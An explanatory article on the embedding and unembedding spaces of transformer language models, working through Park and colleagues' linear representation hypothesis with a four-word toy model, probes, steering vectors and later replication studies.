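# Embedding and unembedding spaces in language models, and how concepts are represented in each

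## What are the embedding and unembedding spaces of a language model?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Most current ones are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns the text into lists of numbers and revises those lists in a series of layers. After the last layer, the model scores each candidate next word by multiplying two lists. One represents the text so far, and the model computes it afresh for each text. The space of these lists is the embedding space. The other list represents the candidate word and is a fixed part of the model, and it belongs to the unembedding space.

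Researchers who study the internals of language models are interested in these spaces because concepts seem to correspond to directions in them. For example, one direction seems to correspond to whether the next word will be French or English, and another to whether it will refer to a man or a woman. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) pointed out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that this claim is ambiguous, because the direction could lie in either space. They gave each concept two representations, one in each space.

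### From a text to a probability

A tokeniser first cuts a text such as "Long live the" into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, here perhaps "Long", "live" and "the". The model then copies each token's row from the input embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. From then on, the model holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) at each token position. This vector is the hidden state, written h with the layer number as index. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

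Each layer reads the hidden state and adds something to it. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier positions, and a small neural network, the MLP, then works on each position alone. The hidden state after the last layer is simply the starting row plus the sum of everything the layers added. At the position of "the", it starts out as little more than a record of the word "the". By the last layer, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it, one multiplication with a fixed matrix is enough to get the next-token prediction out of it. (So-called lenses try to decode the earlier layers in a similar way.)

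Before that multiplication the model normalises the vector, which means roughly that it rescales it to a standard size. The result is the context embedding λ(x), where x is the text. The fixed matrix is the unembedding matrix, and it has one row γ(y), the unembedding vector, for each token y. To score a token, the model takes the inner product of the two vectors: it multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. This score, λ(x)·γ(y), is the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

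P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

The denominator is the same for every y, so we can shorten this to P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Training fixes the unembedding vectors γ(y), so "king" has the same vector whatever the text. The model computes each embedding vector λ(x) by running the text x through all its layers, rather than looking it up in a table.

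gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 24 layers, a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a hidden state of 2,880 numbers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model's unembedding matrix therefore has 201,088 × 2,880 entries, about 579 million. The input table is the same size, and together they make up 1.16 billion of the model's 20.9 billion parameters. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model retrieves only selected rows of the input table but needs every row of the output matrix each time it predicts a token. Google's Gemma 4 E4B has a larger vocabulary, 262,144 tokens, and a narrower hidden state, 2,560 numbers, so its output matrix has 671 million weights.

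### Four words in two dimensions

Nobody can picture 2,880 dimensions, so it helps to have a toy model with two. Its vocabulary is a set of four words that Park and colleagues use as an example: "king", "queen", and their French counterparts "roi" and "reine". The numbers are made up:

γ(king) = (0, 0), γ(queen) = (1, 0), γ(roi) = (1, 1), γ(reine) = (2, 1).

Suppose the text "Long live the" has the context embedding λ = (−1, −1). The logit of "reine" is then (−1)(2) + (−1)(1) = −3. We compute the other three logits the same way, and the exponentials of all four add up to 1.553.

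| Word | Unembedding vector | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.000 | 64.4% |
| queen | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.368 | 23.7% |
| roi | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.135 | 8.7% |
| reine | (2, 1) | −3 | 0.050 | 3.2% |

A different text gives different probabilities with the same four word vectors. If "Vive la" has λ = (1, 2), the logits are 0, 1, 3 and 4, and "reine" has the highest probability, 69.6%.

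### Three things called an embedding

The literature uses "embedding" for at least three different vectors. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, reserves the word for the rows of the input table and calls the later vectors "latents". People often use it for the residual stream at any layer, according to Elhage and colleagues, who avoid this usage partly because they think the vector at one position often carries information about other tokens. Park and colleagues use it for the final vector λ(x), as do Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) in *All or None*. From here on, "embedding space" means the space of context embeddings λ(x), and the other two vectors keep the names "input embedding" and "hidden state".

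The word "unembedding" is also slightly misleading, because the output matrix shouldn't be an inverse of the input table. Elhage and colleagues show why with a transformer that has no layers. This model multiplies a token's input row directly by the unembedding matrix, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which. After "Barack" it should give a high score to "Obama", whereas an inverse of the input table would give the high score to "Barack". In models that learn the two tables separately, Guha found that a token's input and output vectors are mostly close to orthogonal.

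Many models use a single table for both embedding and unembedding, which is called weight tying. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, trace it to 2017 work on recurrent networks, an older architecture, where it saved parameters and improved predictions. The saving matters most in small models. In Pythia 70M, the two separate tables take up over 73% of all parameters. So Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their tables, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 as untied, and Facebook Research's documentation of the Gemma 4 models describes them as tied too.

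In a tied model, γ(king) is also the vector from which the hidden state starts wherever "king" appears in a text. The embedding and unembedding spaces are still distinct, because λ(x) comes out of the layers and has no row in any table. But tying forces one set of rows to serve as both input and output vectors, and the rows tend to end up more like output vectors. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of the model OLMo-1B. They fitted the best linear map from each untied table to the tied one and then measured the cosine between matching rows, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The average was 0.72 for the untied output table and 0.53 for the untied input table. The two versions had somewhat different training data, which could have affected the result, but a second pair of models gave the same order (0.64 against 0.51). Lopardo and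 colleagues attribute this bias toward the output table to the output layer, which makes much larger corrections to the shared table early in training. When they amplified the corrections from the input side, the bias shrank, which is good evidence for their explanation. So it seems reasonable to treat even a tied table as mainly a table of output vectors.

### Same dimension, different kinds of space

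The vectors λ(x) and γ(y) belong to different spaces, although they have the same number of coordinates because an inner product needs two lists of equal length. A shopping basket and a price list differ in a similar way. A basket with 3 loaves and 2 cartons of milk is the list (3, 2), and prices of 2 euros per loaf and 1 euro per carton make the list (2, 1). The inner product is the bill, 8 euros, but adding the price list to the basket makes no sense.

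An unembedding vector acts as a linear function that takes a context embedding and returns a number. The set of all such functions on a space is called its dual space. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, place anything that measures a context embedding in this way in the dual space, and they regard adding it to a context embedding as a type mismatch. Changing the coordinates of both spaces together, in opposite ways, leaves every prediction the same. The softmax formula multiplies context embeddings with unembedding vectors, but never two unembedding vectors with each other, so it does not use the angle between γ(king) and γ(queen).

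Guha treats input embeddings, unembeddings and the model's internal features as sharing one set of nearly orthogonal directions. This is natural for input embeddings and hidden states, because the layers produce hidden states by adding to the input embeddings. Unembedding vectors connect to the hidden state only through the inner product, so it seems safer to treat them as belonging to a separate space.

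The unembedding space also has no meaningful origin. Adding the same vector a to every γ(y) changes every logit by the same amount, λ(x)·a. Exponentiating turns this into a common factor, which cancels when the softmax normalizes. In the toy model, subtracting (1, 0) from all four vectors moves "queen" to the origin and "king" to (−1, 0). For "Long live the", the logits become 1, 0, −1 and −2, each 1 higher than before, and the probabilities don't change.

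Only differences between word vectors matter, then, and for any two words y and y′

log [P(y | x) / P(y′ | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y′)).

For "queen" against "king" after "Long live the", the log-odds are −1, or odds of 0.37 to 1. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector leaves these odds unchanged, so Marconato and colleagues choose one token as a pivot and subtract its vector from all the others. In the toy model, "king" is already at (0, 0), so it can serve as the pivot. Park and colleagues call the unembedding space an affine space, meaning a space with differences between points but no natural zero. The length of a single unembedding vector therefore means little by itself, since a shift can change it.

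Kadav and colleagues used this to reduce rounding errors in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. They subtracted four times the average row from every row of its output matrix, which leaves the predictions unchanged, and then rounded the weights to 4 bits. Rounding makes text generation faster because the computer has less data to read for each prediction. With the simplest rounding method, the divergence from the original predictions was 1.23 without the shift and 0.35 with it. The shift alone would change Gemma 4's predictions, because that model squashes its logits into the range from −30 to 30 before the softmax, and the common amount no longer cancels afterward. Kadav and colleagues therefore had to add it back before the squashing.

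### Directions, probes and steering

Describing how concepts are represented in these spaces requires some linear algebra. A direction is a vector considered without its length, so (1, 1) and (3, 3) have the same direction and (−1, −1) has the opposite one. A subspace is the set of all vectors you can get by scaling and adding one or more given vectors. For example, the multiples of (1, 1) form a one-dimensional subspace, which is a line through the origin. Two vectors are orthogonal if their inner product is zero, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1). The projection of a vector onto a direction is the part of the vector that lies along that direction. The inner product of (2, 1) and (1, 1) is 3, and the inner product of (1, 1) with itself is 2, so the projection of (2, 1) onto (1, 1) is 3/2 times (1, 1), or (1.5, 1.5). The remainder, (0.5, −0.5), is orthogonal to (1, 1).

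Covariance describes how a set of vectors spreads out. The average of the four word vectors is (1, 0.5), and their deviations from it are (−1, −0.5), (0, −0.5), (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). The average square of the first coordinate, its variance, is 0.5, and that of the second is 0.25. The average product of the two coordinates, their covariance, is also 0.25. It is positive because words with a large first coordinate tend to have a large second one. The covariance matrix collects these numbers:

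Cov(γ) = [0.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25], with the semicolon separating the two rows.

A shift common to all words moves the average along with the words, so it leaves this matrix unchanged.

Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the claim that a model represents a concept linearly. The first is that the differences within word pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" lie in a common subspace. The second is that one can measure the concept in a hidden state or context embedding, and the third is that one can change the concept there.

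A linear probe does the measuring. It consists of a vector β and a number b, and it estimates the probability that a concept W is present as

P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Researchers usually find β and b by logistic regression on texts whose answers they already know. In the toy model, the probe with β = (1, 1) and b = 0 gives the exact probability that the next word is French. For "Long live the", this is σ(−2), or 11.9%, the sum of the probabilities of "roi" and "reine". For "Vive la", it is σ(3), or 95.3%.

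Steering means adding a vector v to λ to change the model's output. This changes the logit of each word y by v·γ(y). With v = (0, 1), the logits of "roi" and "reine" rise by 1 and those of "king" and "queen" don't change. After "Long live the", the probability of a French word rises from 11.9% to 26.9%, while the odds of "queen" against "king" and of "reine" against "roi" stay the same. The steering vector, (0, 1), points in a different direction from the probe, (1, 1), although both relate to the same concept.

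## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction among output words?

In the toy model, subtracting γ(king) from γ(roi) gives (1, 1), which is also the French probe. Subtracting γ(queen) from γ(reine) gives (1, 1) too, so the step from English to French is the same for both pairs. A concept is a direction among output words if the step is at least roughly the same for all word pairs that differ only in that concept.

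### Word analogies

Researchers noticed such regularities before transformers existed. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took word vectors from the input layer of a recurrent language model and found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector very close to that of "queen". We would expect this if the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The same kind of arithmetic works in the toy model, where γ(roi) − γ(king) + γ(queen) = (2, 1) = γ(reine).

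Analogy questions soon became a standard test of word vectors. The computed answer to "man is to woman as king is to what?" is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with king − man + woman. The usual rules exclude the three words in the question, which raises scores drastically, according to *Sentence Analogies* (2020). *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) explains how this exclusion can produce the right answer even if the two pairs of words don't differ in the same direction. "Scream" and "screaming" probably have similar vectors, so subtracting one and adding the other barely moves the third word's vector. With the third word excluded, its nearest neighbour wins, and that may be the right answer. Scores also depend heavily on the questions. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% on earlier analogy tests but less than 30% on the larger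 Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) points out that a bad test doesn't show that the steps aren't parallel. Finding out requires comparing the differences between word vectors directly. This matters further in the output space because adding the same vector to every word vector changes the cosines the analogy test uses but leaves the differences unchanged.

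### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues made the idea precise in a paper that first appeared in November 2023. They treat a concept as a variable W that the text influences and that influences the next word. For example, "Long live the" makes the value "male" more likely than "female", and "male" leads to "king" rather than "queen". They consider only concepts with two values and put the values in order, so the directions for male⇒female and female⇒male have opposite signs. They also assume that each word reveals the value of the concept, so "king" implies that W is "male".

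Two output words, Y(0) and Y(1), form a counterfactual pair if changing only the concept W turns the first into the second. "King" and "queen" are such a pair for male⇒female, and so are "man" and "woman". Lee and colleagues give the Golden Gate Bridge as an example of a concept with no natural pairs.

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian aren't, since a word can't become French and Russian at once. Verb tense and noun plurality aren't separable either, because they apply to different kinds of words. Separable concepts may still be correlated. If most French texts were about men, "reine" would be rarer than "roi", but all four combinations would still be possible.

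### The unembedding representation

According to Park and colleagues, a vector γ̄_W is the unembedding representation of a concept W if every counterfactual pair satisfies

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄_W, with α > 0.

The number α can differ from pair to pair, so the differences must have the same direction but can vary in length. The length of γ̄_W is arbitrary, because doubling it and halving every α gives the same differences.

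In the toy model, γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(reine) − γ(roi) are both (1, 0), so (1, 0) is the gender direction. The language direction is (1, 1). The two directions are 45 degrees apart even though the concepts are causally separable, because the definition does not restrict the angle between different concepts.

The positive multiples of a vector form what Park and colleagues call its cone. Earlier work usually used a subspace, which also contains the negative multiples. To see why the sign matters, suppose "roi" and "reine" swapped vectors. The step from "king" to "queen" would still be (1, 0), but the step from "roi" to "reine" would be (−1, 0). Both steps lie in the same one-dimensional subspace, but any text that made "queen" more likely than "king" would also make "roi" more likely than "reine", so no single direction could measure gender in both languages.

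### Why the direction works as a probe

If two words are a counterfactual pair, the definition lets us replace the difference between their vectors in the formula for the log-odds:

log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)))

= α λ(x)·γ̄_W.

Park and colleagues call this result the measurement theorem. The first line is true of any two words in any softmax model. Only the second line can fail in practice, because it requires the same direction to work for every pair. Since α is positive and doesn't depend on the text, the sign of λ(x)·γ̄_W shows which word in each pair the model makes more probable. If the sign is positive for male⇒female, "queen" is more probable than "king", "woman" than "man", and "actress" than "actor".

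After "Long live the", the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are −1, so if the next word is one of these two, it is "queen" with probability σ(−1), or 26.9%. The same holds for "reine" against "roi". For "Vive la", with λ = (1, 2), the inner product with the gender direction is 1 and the probability rises to 73.1%.

The theorem is only about the odds within a pair of words. After "Two plus two equals", a model gives almost no probability to either "king" or "queen", but the log-odds between them are still defined. Park and colleagues caution in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that logit differences are not probabilities. The odds within a pair can stay the same while the probabilities of both words change a lot, because those probabilities also depend on the logits of all other words.

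The unembedding representation is a probe direction computed from word vectors alone, without collecting or labelling texts, so correlations between concepts in a probe's training texts can't affect it. Suppose we instead train a language probe in the toy model on French texts about men, all with λ = (−1, 3), and an equal number of English texts about women, all with λ = (1, −3). Logistic regression starting from zero learns a positive multiple of (−1, 3). This probe classifies every training text correctly, but (−1, 3) equals 3 × (1, 1) − 4 × (1, 0), so it measures gender as well as language. For an English text about a man, with λ = (−2, 1), the direction (−1, 3) gives a score of 5, so the probe classifies the text as French. The language direction (1, 1) gives −1, which correctly classifies it as English.

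For this reason Park and colleagues suggest that one might view the unembedding representation as an ideal probe. But it can isolate a concept only as well as the word pairs do. German capitalises all nouns, so "ami" and "Freund", one of their pairs for French⇒German, differ in capitalisation as well as language. They found that their capitalisation direction overlaps with the language directions, except for French⇒Spanish, where the two languages have similar capitalisation rules. A direction from word pairs can therefore also pick up a correlated concept, though the correlation comes from the vocabulary rather than from the texts.

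### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues looked for such directions in LLaMA-2 7B, a model from 2023 with 32,000 tokens and word vectors of 4,096 numbers. They used 27 concepts with 641 word pairs in total. BATS supplied the pairs for 18 concepts, ChatGPT-4 wrote those for eight more, and the countries and capitals came from an existing list. These are a few of the concepts:

| Concept | Example pair | Number of pairs |
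|---|---|---|
| noun⇒plural | album, albums | 63 |
| English⇒French | April, avril | 46 |
| French⇒Spanish | année, año | 35 |
| thing⇒color | ant, black | 21 |
| thing⇒part | bus, seats | 13 |
| male⇒female | actor, actress | 11 |
| pronoun⇒possessive | he, his | 4 |

Park and colleagues dropped any pair containing a word that wasn't a single token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", for example, so there is no vector γ(princess). Tokens with several uses were harder to handle. The French word "est" is also the beginning of "estuary" and "estrogen", but the token has only one vector. Ordinary words can have several meanings too ("queen" is also a chess piece), so we shouldn't expect the differences between paired words' vectors to be exactly parallel.

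Averaging the 11 differences gives an estimate of the direction for male⇒female. To test it, Park and colleagues left out one pair, say "actor" and "actress", averaged the other ten differences and projected the left-out difference onto this average. They repeated this for each pair, measuring the projections with the causal inner product, which corrects for the covariance of the word vectors. Including the tested pair in the average would make the test too easy, because any difference is partly aligned with an average that contains it. Eleven unrelated differences of equal length would be nearly orthogonal to one another in 4,096 dimensions, but each would still have a cosine of about 0.30 with their average. With four pairs, the cosine would be 0.5.

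For comparison, Park and colleagues projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words onto the same directions. These projections cluster around zero, while those of the counterfactual pairs lie clearly on the positive side for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception is thing⇒part, which doesn't seem to have a common direction.

This is good evidence for a common direction, but weaker evidence that each direction represents a single concept. Averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the average of all first words from the average of all second words, so the estimate doesn't depend on how the words are paired. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which extends the approach to words of several tokens, builds its male⇒female direction this way, from one set of female words and one set of male words.

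The concept thing⇒color passes the test even though an ant and the colour black differ in far more than one respect, so they are hardly a counterfactual pair. It probably passes because all the second words are colours, and colour words have similar vectors. The second words in thing⇒part, such as "seats", have much less in common, which may be why that concept fails. Comparing with random words from the whole vocabulary can't show whether the words in a pair differ only in the concept. A stricter test would shuffle the second words within each concept. If "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, their difference should be closer to the common direction than the difference between "king" and "actress".

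Park and colleagues also tested the French⇒Spanish direction as a probe on real text. They took passages of random length from Wikipedia, 218 in French and 214 in Spanish, and computed the inner product of each context embedding with the direction. According to the theorem, the inner product should be negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones, and the results matched this well. The male⇒female direction didn't separate the two languages. The French⇒Spanish direction came from only 35 word pairs, and the passages were on different subjects, so the probe wasn't just recognising text similar to those pairs.

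### Tests on later models

LLaMA-2 is now an old model, and Lee and colleagues stress that evidence from one model may not carry over to another with different training data or a different architecture. In the closest replication, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), Marinov, Sharma and colleagues ran the leave-one-out test on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. They tested all 28 pairs among four Germanic and four Romance languages, plus three concepts unrelated to language choice. They drew words from bilingual word lists and Google Translate, and again kept only single-token words.

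In Qwen3-4B, male⇒female word pairs separated cleanly from random pairs. Most language pairs separated partially, and closely related languages did worse. Dutch and Swedish, for example, had a weaker common direction, though still stronger than chance would produce. Similar languages share many spellings, so a token may often belong to both, which breaks the assumption that each word belongs to one identifiable language. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet, so these results don't show how well the method works for pairs such as English and Chinese.

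*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reused the 27 concepts on four smaller models, one each from the SmolLM2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families. It found that the difference between the two words in a concept pair lies more along the directions in which word vectors vary most than the difference between two random words does. Concept pairs therefore differ from random pairs in these models too, but this comparison doesn't test whether the pairs of one concept share a direction.

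Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, also used the 27 lists, on models from the Pythia, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 families. They ran the words through each model and compared the resulting representations, so their results are about hidden states rather than output vectors. The average difference for a concept aligned with the weights of a classifier for the same concept, and much less with the weights of classifiers for other concepts. Some of this alignment is unavoidable because they trained the classifiers on the same pairs.

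The Wikipedia test on Qwen3-4B partly supports the claim that these directions measure only their own concept. Marinov and colleagues found that directions involving French or Spanish separated French passages from Spanish ones well, while male⇒female and German⇒English did not. But Italian⇒Portuguese also separated them to some extent, though the passages were in neither language. Marinov and colleagues attribute this to structure that related languages share. If so, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction captures more than the choice between those two languages, perhaps including shared spelling patterns, and a probe built from it would also respond to texts in other Romance languages.

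## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction in the hidden state?

The direction from "king" to "queen" measures gender in a context embedding. To change the gender, we need a vector to add to the context embedding, and a natural candidate is the difference between two context embeddings. In the shopping comparison, the difference between two baskets is a list of items to add or remove, so it makes sense to apply it to a third basket. Park and colleagues therefore define a concept's second representation with pairs of texts instead of pairs of words. Their definition covers only the final hidden state, which the model multiplies directly with the word vectors. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs don't justify using this definition to support claims about earlier layers.

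### Pairs of texts that differ in one concept

Park and colleagues' example is the pair "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Call the two context embeddings λ₀ and λ₁, and let W be the concept male⇒female. The pair has to meet two conditions. The first is that the second text makes a female next word more probable:

P(W = 1 | λ₁) / P(W = 1 | λ₀) > 1.

The second is that, for every concept Z that is causally separable from W,

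P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀).

This is easier to read in the equivalent form P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀). If Z is language, French words have the same share of the probability among female words after both texts, and likewise among male words. Replacing "He" with "She" may move probability from "king" to "queen" and from "roi" to "reine", but it must not make French more likely relative to English within either gender. The same must hold for capitalisation and every other separable concept.

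A vector λ̄_W is the embedding representation of W if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W for every pair of context embeddings that meets both conditions.

### How the two representations are related

Park and colleagues prove a lemma that connects this direction to the word directions. If Z is any concept separable from W, then

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0.

The proof applies the log-odds formula to both texts and subtracts. Suppose the next word is "king", "queen", "roi" or "reine". By the second condition, the odds of "roi" against "king" are the same after both texts, so

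(λ₁ − λ₀)·(γ(roi) − γ(king)) = 0.

The first bracket is a positive multiple of λ̄_W and the second is a positive multiple of the language direction γ̄_Z, so λ̄_W·γ̄_Z is also zero. For the other half, the shares of French and English within each gender are fixed, so the female words gain probability only if the odds of "queen" against "king" rise. The same subtraction then gives a positive number, so λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0.

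The proof works only if we read both conditions as applying within each such set of four words. Across the whole vocabulary, the share of French words could stay the same while the odds of "roi" against "king" rise, for example if the second text also raises the probability of subjects for which the model rarely uses French.

### Measuring and changing in the four-word example

In the toy model, the gender direction among the words is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1). By the lemma, a vector that changes only gender has a zero dot product with (1, 1) and a positive dot product with (1, 0), so it must be a positive multiple of (1, −1). A vector that changes only language has a zero dot product with (1, 0) and a positive dot product with (1, 1), so it must be a positive multiple of (0, 1), the steering vector from the first example.

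| Concept | Probe direction | Steering direction |
|---|---|---|
| male⇒female | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| English⇒French | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Suppose we nevertheless add the gender probe (1, 0) to a context embedding. The logit of "queen" rises by 1 relative to "king", as intended, but so does the logit of "roi". Adding (1, −1) also raises "queen" by 1 relative to "king", and it raises "roi" by 0. For "Long live the", the probabilities are:

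| Word | Before | After adding (1, 0) | After adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 64.4% | 36.6% | 44.0% |
| queen | 23.7% | 36.6% | 44.0% |
| roi | 8.7% | 13.4% | 6.0% |
| reine | 3.2% | 13.4% | 6.0% |

Both vectors make the next word equally likely to be male or female. But (1, 0) also raises the probability of a French word from 11.9% to 26.9%, whereas (1, −1) leaves it at 11.9%.

The steering direction is just as unsuitable for measuring. After "Vive la", with λ = (1, 2), the model prefers the female words, as the gender probe showed. But the product of λ with the steering direction (1, −1) is −1, because it also depends on whether the text is French.

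The mismatch arises because the two word directions are 45 degrees apart. If they were orthogonal, the gender probe would have a dot product of zero with the language direction and could also serve as the steering direction.

### What the intervention theorem guarantees

Park and colleagues' intervention theorem is about adding cλ̄_W to any context embedding, where the number c sets the strength. If two words differ only in a separable concept, such as "king" and "roi", the odds between them stay the same for every c. If they differ only in W, such as "king" and "queen", the odds of the second word against the first rise as c grows. This follows from the lemma, because the log-odds of any two words change by c times the product of λ̄_W with the difference between their vectors. With c = 3 in the toy model, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" after "Long live the" go from −1 to 2, while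 those of "roi" against "king" stay at −2.

Like the measurement theorem, this one is only about odds within word pairs, not about probabilities.

To test the theorem on LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues used 15 unfinished texts that the model would continue with "king", including "Long live the". They calculated the steering vectors from the word vectors rather than from pairs of texts. Adding the male⇒female vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but didn't change the odds of "King" relative to "king". The capitalisation vector raised "King" but not "queen", relative to "king", and the French⇒Spanish vector changed neither. They repeated this with the other 24 concepts. Using many texts adds little, because the formula makes the change in log-odds identical in every context. In effect, the test checks whether each vector has a zero inner product with a few differences between word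 vectors.

Marinov and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their three newer models. The log-odds mostly moved in the expected direction, by amounts that varied between language pairs, but the vectors gave little control over the text the models generated. This is consistent with the theorem, because a vector can make a French word more likely relative to its English translation while both remain improbable.

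### What the difference between two texts contains

Park and colleagues concede that pairs of texts that fit the definition are hard to find in practice, since the second condition requires exact equality for every separable concept at once. Even the monarch pair probably fails, because "She" suggests Victoria or one of the Elizabeths and "He" suggests a different set of monarchs, so the model may expect words from different centuries. The lemma lets us check a pair against any separable concept whose word direction we know, because the difference between the two texts' embeddings should have a zero inner product with that direction. A pair that passes these checks may still fail for a concept we didn't think to test.

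Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, describe what an ordinary difference contains. If context embeddings are linear in the underlying concepts, the difference between two of them is the sum of the shifts in all the concepts that changed. Going from "pretty pink round matte frame" to "ugly grey round metallic frame", for example, changes three. In the toy model, the difference between "Vive la" and "Long live the" is

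(1, 2) − (−1, −1) = (2, 3) = 2 × (1, −1) + 5 × (0, 1).

It contains a shift in gender as well as the shift in language, which makes sense because "la" is feminine.

Researchers usually average over many pairs, hoping that the unwanted shifts cancel. Nguyen and Leng justify this statistically in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025). They scale the differences to the same length and treat them as random samples scattered evenly around the concept's true direction. The best estimate of that direction is then the sum of the scaled differences.

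But averaging won't remove an unwanted shift that goes the same way in most pairs. In the probe example's skewed texts, French texts about men are at (−1, 3) and English texts about women are at (1, −3). Every French-minus-English difference is (−2, 6), so the average is too, however many texts we collect. Adding that average raises the log-odds of French by 4 and lowers the log-odds of female by 2.

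The same thing happens in real models. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction for an image generator's text encoder, computed from prompts such as "A shot of a young woman" and "A shot of a old man". Steering with it changed gender as well as age. For ten concepts, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared vectors from a balanced set of examples with vectors from a set in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The skewed vectors, computed as simple averages, had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and their steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

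Some confounds are harder to notice. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to capture logical reasoning, built by contrasting a model's successes with its failures. If most of the failures are cases with the same answer, the vector largely captures a preference for one answer over the other. Adding it can improve the score on some questions without improving the reasoning.

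In their later experiments for *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues used 10,000 passages of ordinary web text instead of matched pairs. They picked out contexts where Gemma-3-4B's most likely next words were, for example, English, and others where they were French, then subtracted one group's average context embedding from the other's. The result is a difference between context embeddings, so adding it to another context embedding is legitimate. But it also contains whatever else distinguishes English web pages from French ones.

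Joshi and colleagues try to separate the shifts in pairs where several unknown concepts change at once. Their method looks for a set of directions that accounts for each pair's difference with as few changes as possible. It can't separate two concepts that always change together. On Gemma-2-2B and data with two correlated concepts, the concepts it recovered had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true labels. Linear probes reached 0.77 on the same data and 0.88 on data where only language varied.

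### Does the definition always give a direction?

A concept's probe direction depends only on its own word pairs, but its steering direction depends on every other concept that counts as separable. Suppose the toy model's second concept were capitalisation instead of language, with the direction (0, 1), so that "King" is at (0, 1). The steering vector for gender would then need a zero dot product with (0, 1), so it would be (1, 0) instead of (1, −1). The vectors for "king" and "queen" would stay the same, and so would the probe direction for gender.

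It isn't always clear which concepts should count as separable. A German noun without its capital letter, such as "freund", is misspelled, but a model can still output it. If capitalisation is separable from English⇒German, the steering vector must not change the odds of "Freund" against "freund"; otherwise, it may raise them. This choice probably matters, because Marinov and colleagues found that German directions overlap with capitalisation in newer models too.

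The word pairs can also be ambiguous. Nguyen and Leng note that "king" and "queen" fit a change of gender, but also a change from k-words to q-words or from one playing card to the next lower one. Further pairs such as "man" and "woman" rule out the other two readings. Their more serious objection is that truthfulness has no counterfactual pairs, because no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. A definition of concepts based on the next word therefore doesn't apply to truthfulness.

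Even a concept with good word pairs may have no embedding representation. Park and colleagues prove a converse to their lemma, showing that a vector with the right products is the embedding representation. The converse requires d − 1 separable concepts, where d is the number of dimensions, and their word directions must form a basis together with that of W. A basis is a set of independent directions from which we can build every vector in the space. The toy model has two dimensions, so language alone is enough to fix the steering direction for gender. LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions, so gender would need 4,095 suitable concepts, but Park and colleagues studied 27 in total.

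When there are too few concepts, the vectors that qualify can point in different directions. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the toy model that is 0 for all four words. Then (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 5) both raise "queen" relative to "king" without changing "roi" relative to "king". They would affect a word like "crown" differently if its third coordinate isn't 0. No single direction covers both vectors, so gender has no embedding representation.

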